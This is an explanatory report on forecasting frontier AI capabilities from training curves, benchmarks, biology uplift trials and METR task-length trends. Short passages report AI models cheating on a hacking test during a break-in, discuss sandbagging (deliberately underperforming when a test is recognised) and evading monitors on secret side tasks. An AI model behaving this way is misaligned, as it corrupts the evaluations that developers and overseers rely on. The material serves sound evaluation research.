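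During a run, the developer doesn't yet know L(1) but can find the value that best fits the early part of the curve to the common shape. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves collapsed onto the common shape only if the models had the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per parameter, and a matching setting for how long past updates influence the weights. Meta's Llama 2 models differed in these respects, and their curves did not collapse.

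Bergsma and colleagues used the method to choose between training settings without finishing every run. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 30% of training was enough to pick a setting with nearly the best final loss, and for a 3.3-billion-parameter model, 10% was enough. This is mainly evidence that the method ranks runs correctly, which is easier than predicting each final loss exactly.

The common curve also shows when a forecast no longer applies. In one run, the loss visibly rose only after 90% of training, but comparing the run with a smaller model showed that the problem had begun at about 60%. The cause was a numerical error in the software.

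*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, in which forecasters predicted the rest of 682 real training runs from the first 20% of each. The baseline forecast was that the last observed value would never change. On pretraining runs, the best curve-fitting program had 66% less error than this baseline, and the best language model, Claude Opus 5, had 70% less. Showing a language model the complete curves of three related runs cut its error on loss curves by a further 39%, so a developer with good records of past runs has an advantage over an outsider.

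Forecasters also need to know what the developer plans to do next. Zhao and colleagues trained small models and, in some runs, froze part of the network after the first 20%. Two language models, given a description of the change, correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Choosing the run that was ahead at the time worked in only 46% of pairs. A regulator who could see the loss curve but not the training plan would miss such changes.

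### From loss to ability

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provided the main early evidence that a developer can convert a forecast of loss into a forecast of ability. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same data and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how long they had trained.

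On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, including the MMLU exam and the GSM8K mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. A developer that had seen this in earlier models could predict that a run expected to reach a loss of 2.0 would acquire these abilities, even if every checkpoint so far had scored at chance.

But the 2.2 threshold does not apply to other model families. The OpenLLaMA models that Snell and colleagues studied began to improve on MMLU only when loss fell to about 1.81, so at a loss of 2.0 they would still be guessing, while Du and colleagues' models would already be doing better than chance. Part of the difference may come from measurement, since loss depends on the test text and on how the tokenizer splits it. Du and colleagues used the same data, tokenizer and model design throughout.

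*LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared models' training loss with their loss on other tasks and found that the training data matters most to the relationship between the two. This is a serious problem for forecasts made during a run, because the data often changes before the end. Bergsma and colleagues note that most language models now train late in the run on benchmark practice questions or on specially chosen mathematics, code or instructions. A forecast based on the first 20% of the run would leave out the effect of this material.

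Loss falls further as the learning rate comes down, so a model could cross the loss threshold for an ability late in the run, after most of the scheduled tests.

Researchers can sometimes find signs of an ability inside a model before it shows in test scores. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* examined public checkpoints of language models that were learning to copy repeated sequences. In one model, OLMo-1, the internal mechanism that precedes copying was present after 8 billion training tokens, and the ability passed its threshold by 12 billion. In OLMo-2, the mechanism was present at 1 billion tokens and the ability by 21 billion. A small model from another family lost part of its copying mechanism later in training, so an ability can also fade.

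This appears to be the closest published work to a checkpoint-based forecast of a dangerous ability, and it is still far from one. Researchers already knew which mechanism to look for, but nobody has identified a comparable precursor for planning a network attack. Some training runs also differ substantially from others, although abilities usually appear at similar stages, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings.

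### Reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, the developer watches the reward, usually the share of attempts that succeed, rise with compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe this rise with an S-shaped law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited compute. The midpoint M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B describes how steep the curve is.

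Khatri and colleagues tested the law on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) and continued training to 100,000. They measured success on 1,000 problems held out of the training set. The fit predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the actual curve levelled off at about 65%. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by no more than 1.5 percentage points, and they suggest allowing an error of 2 points.

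Forecasting to twice the compute was less impressive here than it sounds. With the fitted midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours and B of 1.7, the formula implies that the model had already made 93% of its eventual gain when the forecast began, and would have made 98% by the end. The second half of the run could raise performance by only about 3 percentage points, so a forecaster who assumed no further progress would also have been close.

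Forecasting from the lower part of the curve is much harder. Take a simple version of the law, with R₀ = 0 and B = 1:

score = A / (1 + M/C)

The table compares two models with different ceilings and midpoints.

| Compute C | Score if A = 0.6 and M = 10 | Score if A = 0.9 and M = 15.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

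At C = 2, the scores differ by 0.3 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 problems, chance would typically move each score by about 1 point, so the developer could not tell which curve its model was on. The difference becomes clear only near C = 10, where it is about 5 points. The developer must therefore train to roughly the curve's midpoint before it can estimate the ceiling, and it does not know beforehand where the midpoint is. If the capability threshold were 70%, only a model with the higher ceiling would reach it, at about C = 54.

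The choice of formula can matter as much as noise in the data. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, to the same 50,000 GPU-hours. It gave a ceiling of 100%, which fell to 74% when they left out more of the early data. They could reject these figures because they had continued the run, but a developer deciding whether to continue would not have the later results.

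Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found the same ambiguity in practice. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps and fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. When the training also included programming, progress slowed as the S-shaped curve predicted, and the straight line overestimated it by a growing margin. Both models started from the same base model, so which formula predicted better depended on the training tasks.

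The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but erratic for programming and planning. Training on the same mathematics problems also moved the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many unrelated tests. A developer that measures only the rewarded task could therefore miss a change in a dangerous ability.

Pretraining results may help predict how well a model will perform after reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with up to 1 billion parameters, using 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would solve puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models trained on more games also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern.

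Shen and colleagues did not try to predict the ceiling, which they say is impossible to identify reliably until a run is long enough for performance to level off. They also excluded the hardest puzzles from their overall scores because the models rarely solved them. So the law, like OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, omits the problems that small models can hardly solve.

An earlier reinforcement-learning run can help predict a new one. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) reports that different training runs tended to improve the same base model on the same problems. The median correlation was 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for another. The earlier run predicted improvement better than any signal from the base models, but not well enough to rule out improvement on a particular problem.

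Some reinforcement-learning runs do not follow a smooth curve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models from two families that made almost no progress on several programming tasks for a long time, then improved abruptly. One of them later collapsed. A theoretical analysis, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), shows how late, abrupt improvement can happen when the next level of difficulty is far above the last. Training on easier problems continues to improve the model internally, but its reward on harder ones stays near zero until shortly before it masters them. In such a run, the developer cannot conclude from an early score of zero that the model will still fail at the end.

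Real reward curves are also noisy. When Zhao and colleagues tested forecasts from the first 20% of reinforcement-learning runs, the best curve-fitting program in their main comparison reduced the error by 13%, compared with 66% for pretraining. Claude Opus 5 reduced it by 43%, partly because it could read the training plan. No method reliably identified runs that were about to fail.

### How much notice is left

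A developer can usefully forecast pretraining loss from the first 10 to 30% of a run if it has comparable smaller runs and keeps to its plan. A forecast made 20% of the way through a nine-month run would leave about seven months, plus the time for post-training. That is enough time to improve misuse classifiers but not to complete the urgent measures to protect weights.

The developer gets this much notice of an ability only if it already knows how the ability depends on loss. It usually won't know this for a new dangerous ability, so it must wait for a checkpoint that performs above chance. That checkpoint could come as late as the last few weeks of the run.

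Forecasts leave developers less time to prepare during reinforcement learning. The successful forecasts began about halfway through, when progress had already slowed. If reinforcement learning took two months, the developer would have about one month left, enough to isolate the training environment but not to build new classifiers.

A developer can make up for this by training in stages and forecasting only one doubling of compute at a time. In the example with two ceilings, a developer at C = 2 cannot tell whether the score at C = 100 will be 0.55 or 0.78. But the two curves give similar scores at C = 4, 0.17 and 0.18. If the capability threshold were 0.7, the developer could safely approve training to C = 4 and then measure again. Six doublings from C = 2 would take it past C = 100. Training in stages would not protect against an abrupt jump within a stage, so the developer would still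 have to treat each stage as potentially dangerous while it ran.

Pausing between stages gives the developer as much time as it is willing to pay for, but thieves could still steal the checkpoints it has saved.

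## Why dangerous thresholds are harder to forecast than benchmark averages

In the backtests, average scores were much easier to predict than scores on single tasks, and dangerous thresholds add further difficulties. Better statistics can correct for some of these, but fitting curves to test scores can't remove the ones that come from the difference between doing well on a test and causing harm in the world.

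### Errors cancel in an average

Suppose a developer forecasts a model's score on each of 100 tasks, and the error of each forecast has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of 20 points. If the errors are independent, overestimates partly offset underestimates, and the error of the average score has a standard deviation of 20/√100 = 2 points, even though the forecast for any single task is still typically wrong by about 20 points.

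Real errors are rarely independent, because a training recipe that works better than expected raises many scores at once. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average's error is

20 × √(0.01 + 0.99ρ)

| Correlation between errors | Typical error on one task | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 2.0 points |
| 0.1 | 20 points | 6.6 points |
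| 0.3 | 20 points | 11.1 points |
| 1 | 20 points | 20 points |

Even a weak correlation between forecast errors on different tasks removes most of the benefit of averaging, and adding more tasks hardly helps. Owen found average errors of 6 points for an overall score and 18 for single tasks. A correlation of 0.1 would produce about that ratio, although he measured the two errors on different sets of tasks.

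Suppose that each of the 100 tasks has its own danger threshold, 40 points above the forecast. If errors follow a bell curve, each task has a 2.3% chance of crossing its threshold. If the errors are also independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one task crosses, while the average score will probably be within 4 points of its forecast. A company that watched only the average would see nothing unusual. If the errors are instead perfectly correlated, the chance of any crossing falls to 2.3%, but all 100 tasks would cross together.

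A developer can test the dangerous ability itself with many tasks, such as 100 hacking exercises instead of one, and forecast the average score. Averaging reduces errors peculiar to a single exercise, but not errors that all the exercises share. For example, if reinforcement learning on programming works better than anyone expected, the forecast could be too low for every exercise.

### Wrong answers add noise to multiple-choice scores

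Researchers dispute how far sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They follow a score through the steps that produce it:

log p(correct) → p(correct) → p(correct) / Σ p(listed answers) → right or wrong

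A language model gives some probability to every possible continuation of a text, including continuations that are not among the listed answers to a multiple-choice question. Scoring the model on such a question starts with the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, which is closely related to pretraining loss. The next steps convert this logarithm to an ordinary probability and divide it by the total probability of all the listed answers, which gives the correct answer's share. The model gets the question right if that share is the largest.

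Schaeffer and colleagues used five model families and twelve benchmarks to measure how closely the result for each question followed training compute at each stage of scoring. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 at the first stage. Comparing the correct answer with the other listed answers reduced that share to about 40%, and marking the result right or wrong reduced it further.

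Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong answer, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster who predicted the 0.4 exactly would still not know whether the model would answer correctly.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts in probability between wrong answers do not cancel over many questions, because they matter only when one of those answers competes with the correct one. They explain well why forecasts of single questions fail, but their claim about averages is harder to reconcile with the results of Krajewski and colleagues, who fitted accuracy directly and predicted it to within about 2 points on average.

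The problem also disappears when a test has no list of answers to choose from, as when a model must write a program that runs. Forecasters who have to use multiple-choice tests could fit a separate trend to each wrong answer on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest this but have not shown that it works. In their data, the probability of wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct one.

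### A test score is only a proxy for harm

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens something that was holding back a particular person or group. A forecaster therefore has to predict the test score and know what that score would mean for a would-be attacker.

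High test scores have not settled whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.22, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model had crossed the threshold, and applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution.

Uplift trials come closer to measuring the threshold because they compare people who have a model with people who have only ordinary resources. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests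 that had expert results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks modelled on reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, and about half, chosen at random, could also use leading AI models with the misuse classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

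The result surprised people who knew the field. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists had given a median forecast of 27% with AI and 12% without.

The trial is better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and 40% of the participants who had access to them never uploaded an image to ask for help.

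A trial's result depends on whom the researchers recruit and what they count as success. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) fixed these choices in advance. For biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. They planned attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Experts rated some plans made with the model as high for instruction as an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons.

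Different participants might have produced a different result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also warns that results depend on the people and resources involved.

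Trials quick enough to fit a release schedule tend to be too small to show whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either Beam, a new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. The difference between the two models' results was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was far from the rest. The developer concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but a small comparison between two models can't establish that.

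A larger trial takes much longer. Hong and colleagues' trial occupied four people for over a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), and developers launched four frontier models while it ran. METR proposes large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use in between. This is a sensible way to learn how scores relate to real help, though collecting five data points at that rate would take two years. METR also limits the proposal to releases that a developer can reverse.

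Even a perfect trial would not measure how much laboratory success raises the risk of an attack. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. The median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters thought a fivefold improvement in the laboratory would roughly double the risk, but nobody can check this judgement against data.

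### Many steps can make steady progress look sudden

The arithmetic that makes correct ten-token answers appear suddenly also applies to an attack with ten steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability q, the whole attack succeeds with probability q^10.

| Success rate of each step | Success rate of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

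A gain of 15 percentage points at each step turns an attack that fails nine times in ten into one that usually works.

One difficult step can also hide progress on all the others. If nine steps each succeed 95% of the time and the tenth only 10%, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. Improving the tenth step to 95% raises this to about 60%. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored stages, but no more of its members finished the core tasks than in the group without AI. It was not ahead at the final stage of assembling DNA, a task on which the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

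An Anthropic trial of Claude Mythos Preview shows that a newer model can help people make fewer errors and still leave them far from success. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points, and an error at any of them would make the procedure fail. The 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 of these fatal errors, and the 12 who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be notable.

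If errors were independent and equally likely at every point, an average of 6.6 fatal errors per procedure would mean about a 0.03% chance of completing one with none. That chance would be 0.7% at an average of 4.3 and 15% at 1.8. The average falls by similar amounts each time, but the chance of avoiding every fatal error rises more than 500-fold overall. These percentages are illustrative, since some points are surely harder than others.

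A sudden rise in the success rate of a multi-step attack may still be predictable. A forecaster can measure the success rate of each step, extend the trends and multiply the results, which may give warning while the whole attack still almost always fails. But multiplying magnifies small errors. For a ten-step attack, someone who forecasts 90% success per step when the true figure is 95% will predict 35% for the whole attack instead of 60%.

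The forecaster also has to know whether an attacker can retry a failed step. One retry per step raises the success rate of each step from 80% to 96%, and that of the ten-step attack from 11% to 66%. Retrying helps only if the attacker notices the failure, and someone in a laboratory may not discover an early mistake until the end.

### Tools and test conditions change the score

A person using a model may achieve less than the model could alone. In the on-screen trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices using them. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview write the virus procedure as an agent, five runs averaged 4.0 fatal errors, slightly fewer than the average for the biologists it had assisted. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can now do some biological design work themselves. A forecast based on how well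 novices use a chatbot would not account for this change.

Small changes to a test can shift scores by as much as the differences between models. Anthropic updated its version of the virology test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but their order reversed on the new one, where Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but a forecaster who mixed results from both versions could mistake them for a trend.

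A model's behaviour can also make its scores misleading. Models may refuse dangerous questions, so Anthropic ran several of its tests on a version trained without the usual safeguards, but even that version occasionally refused. During the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models obtained information that helped them cheat on the hacking test they were taking. A score obtained by cheating would overstate their ability on the test's own tasks, although the break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability.

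A model that recognises a test could deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1 when it monitored the model. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

A growing bias distorts a forecast more than a constant one. If every model scored 10 points too low, the trend would still have the right slope, and the forecaster could correct it by adding 10 points. But if newer models recognised tests more often and held back more, measured progress would be slower than actual progress, and the forecast would fall further below the truth with each generation.

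Developers can partly address this by retesting older models with the newest tools and the same settings, so that the trend reflects changes in the models rather than in the testing. They can also fine-tune a model on the task, which may reveal an ability it has but isn't using.

### Release multiplies the number of attempts

A test may contain a few thousand requests, while users of a popular model send billions a day. A dangerous answer that is too rare to appear in testing may therefore appear soon after release. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, a million requests have a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

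Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a small sample. For each request, they estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be above zero even if the model refuses nearly every time. They then look at how the highest probability in a sample grows with the number of requests n:

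−log p_max(n) = A × n^(−β)

A and β are positive constants. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It has the same form as the one OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's programming scores, with the number of requests in place of compute. Jones and colleagues fit their formula to only the ten highest probabilities, because data from ordinary requests is of little use for predicting the worst ones.

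Suppose the most effective of 100 requests works 1% of the time, and the most effective of 1,000 works 5% of the time. The formula predicts about 14% for the most effective of 10,000 and 28% for the most effective of 100,000. A developer could learn that a reliable way around the safeguards probably exists before anyone has found it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with up to 100,000 automatically written requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. Some misses were very large, and the average error in the main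 comparison was equivalent to a factor of about 50.

Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, though a model's answers may differ from what it would do in practice.

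The forecasts assume that requests after release resemble those in the test. Real attackers learn from failures and change their approach, so the true risk could be much higher than the forecast. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from a few thousand requests to billions would require a factor of around a million. They suggest updating the forecast with real requests after release, which would reduce both problems if the developer expanded access gradually. Since the method needs replies from the model, it can inform a decision to release the model but not a decision to train it.

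## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI agents can complete

Unlike most test scores, a model's time horizon measures how much work the model could do unaided, in terms of the hours a skilled human would need. A forecaster can plot the horizons of successive models against release date and extend the trend without knowing how the models were trained or how much compute they used.

### From human working times to a trend

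METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A larger version, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, January 2026), has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result.

METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete the tasks while being timed. Usually about four people attempt each task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

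AI agents then attempt each task, typically six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. For every model, METR fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, p is the agent's chance of success, and σ is the S-shaped function from the backtests. The fit supplies h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate q follows from the same curve:

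h_q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

For q = 80%, this gives h × (1/4)^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. These horizons describe the difficulty of the tasks. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' horizons over time:

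log₂ h = a + d/D

where d is the release date and D is the doubling time.

### How fast horizons have grown

In March 2025 METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The long-run figure stayed at 196 days with the updated tasks, but METR reused its old results for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The doubling time was 131 days (95% confidence interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

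Some of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Changing the tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the measured growth between them faster.

METR published its latest measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

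### Extrapolating to a month of work

Suppose a company sets its capability threshold for autonomy at tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours, at 50% success. That is 3.8 doublings beyond Opus 4.6's 12 hours. A model would reach the threshold in April 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, or in May 2027, about 11 months sooner, if each takes four. Each additional doubling needed to reach the threshold would widen the gap between the two dates by three months.

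The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and for an 80% success rate.

| Required horizon | Success rate | Date if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 50% | February 2027 | September 2026 | 5 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 50% | April 2028 | May 2027 | 11 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 50% | May 2030 | July 2028 | 22 months |
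| Working week | 80% | January 2029 | October 2027 | 15 months |
| Working month | 80% | April 2030 | June 2028 | 21 months |
| Working year | 80% | May 2032 | September 2029 | 32 months |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the forecast date for month-long tasks by 13 months on the faster trend and 24 months on the slower one. The choice of success rate therefore matters at least as much as the choice of trend, and it depends on the danger. A saboteur who must avoid detection may need to succeed nearly every time, while a hacker who can try again may need only one success in five. The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 puts its 20% horizon at about 124 hours. At that success rate, a model would have reached the month-long threshold by May 2026 on either trend, although METR's suite has no tasks of that length to check this against.

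### How earlier extrapolations turned out

The seven-month doubling time underestimated progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. The trend projected a horizon of 3.3 hours a year later, but Opus 4.6 reached 12. Even a four-month doubling time would have given only 8 hours.

The estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the low end is above what the seven-month trend predicted. Cotra (2026) gives this interval in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. As recently as January, she had forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

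METR originally extrapolated that AI agents would reach a month-long task horizon in 2030. Applying the same doubling time to Opus 4.6 moves the date up to 2028 because the starting point is higher.

Forecasts are harder to check against Claude Mythos Preview, which had a limited release in April 2026. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to that date gives a time horizon of 4 hours if horizons double every seven months, and about 11 hours if they double every four. METR added the model to its public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 8 May, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The timing suggests that the model's measurement was near or above that level. Both trends therefore probably underestimated the model's time horizon, but the size of the error is unknown.

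The November 2026 measurement of about a working week falls between the table's two dates for that horizon, September 2026 and February 2027. This is a weak test because METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

Some extrapolations predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, included a curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong forum thread, noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes in August 2025. Opus 4.6's was still only 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026.

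### How much the readings depend on METR's choices

The choice of tasks matters most, and a few tasks can make a large difference near the top of the range. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. When METR (2026) left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the problems, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

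Horizon estimates also depend on the fitting method. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its procedure, a term that made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Failures on very short tasks can also raise a model's 50% horizon. METR's formula makes success on these tasks nearly certain, so an occasional failure flattens the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Fitting other reasonable curves reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

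Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, because the largest values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

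*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the time people take to complete tasks through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because METR would then have underestimated how long those tasks take. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

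An error that affects all models equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Such a shift matters for a gate to the extent that it moves the predicted date.

| Change in assumptions | Effect on the horizon | Shift in date at a 4-month doubling time | Shift in date at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 correction | Up to 20% shorter | 1 month | 2 months |
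| Only unpublished tasks (Opus 4.6) | 40% shorter | 3 months | 5 months |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 5 months | 8 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% (Opus 4.6) | 10 times shorter | 13 months | 24 months |
| From the top to the bottom of Opus 4.6's 95% interval | 12 times shorter | 15 months | 25 months |

The last row overstates the problem for forecasts based on the full trend, because errors for different models partly cancel when METR fits a line to many models. It is about right for forecasts that extrapolate from the newest model alone.

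### Other fields and messier work

METR's tasks come mostly from programming, and METR (2026) reports that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in programming, but horizons for tasks that require seeing and operating a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. At a four-month doubling time, horizons for screen tasks would take 21 to 27 months to reach the current programming horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

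*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to 17 unusual machine-learning problems. Its author could not afford to time people, so he asked four language models how long a typical researcher would need. Horizons doubled every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8) between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's horizon was 37.7 hours, three times METR's figure. The author also estimated the times for three of the problems himself, and his estimates were three to eight times lower than the language models'. Adjusting all the times to match his brought the horizons close to METR's but lengthened the doubling time only to 5.7 months. As in ErnestScribbler's analysis, the growth rate was much more robust than the horizons themselves.

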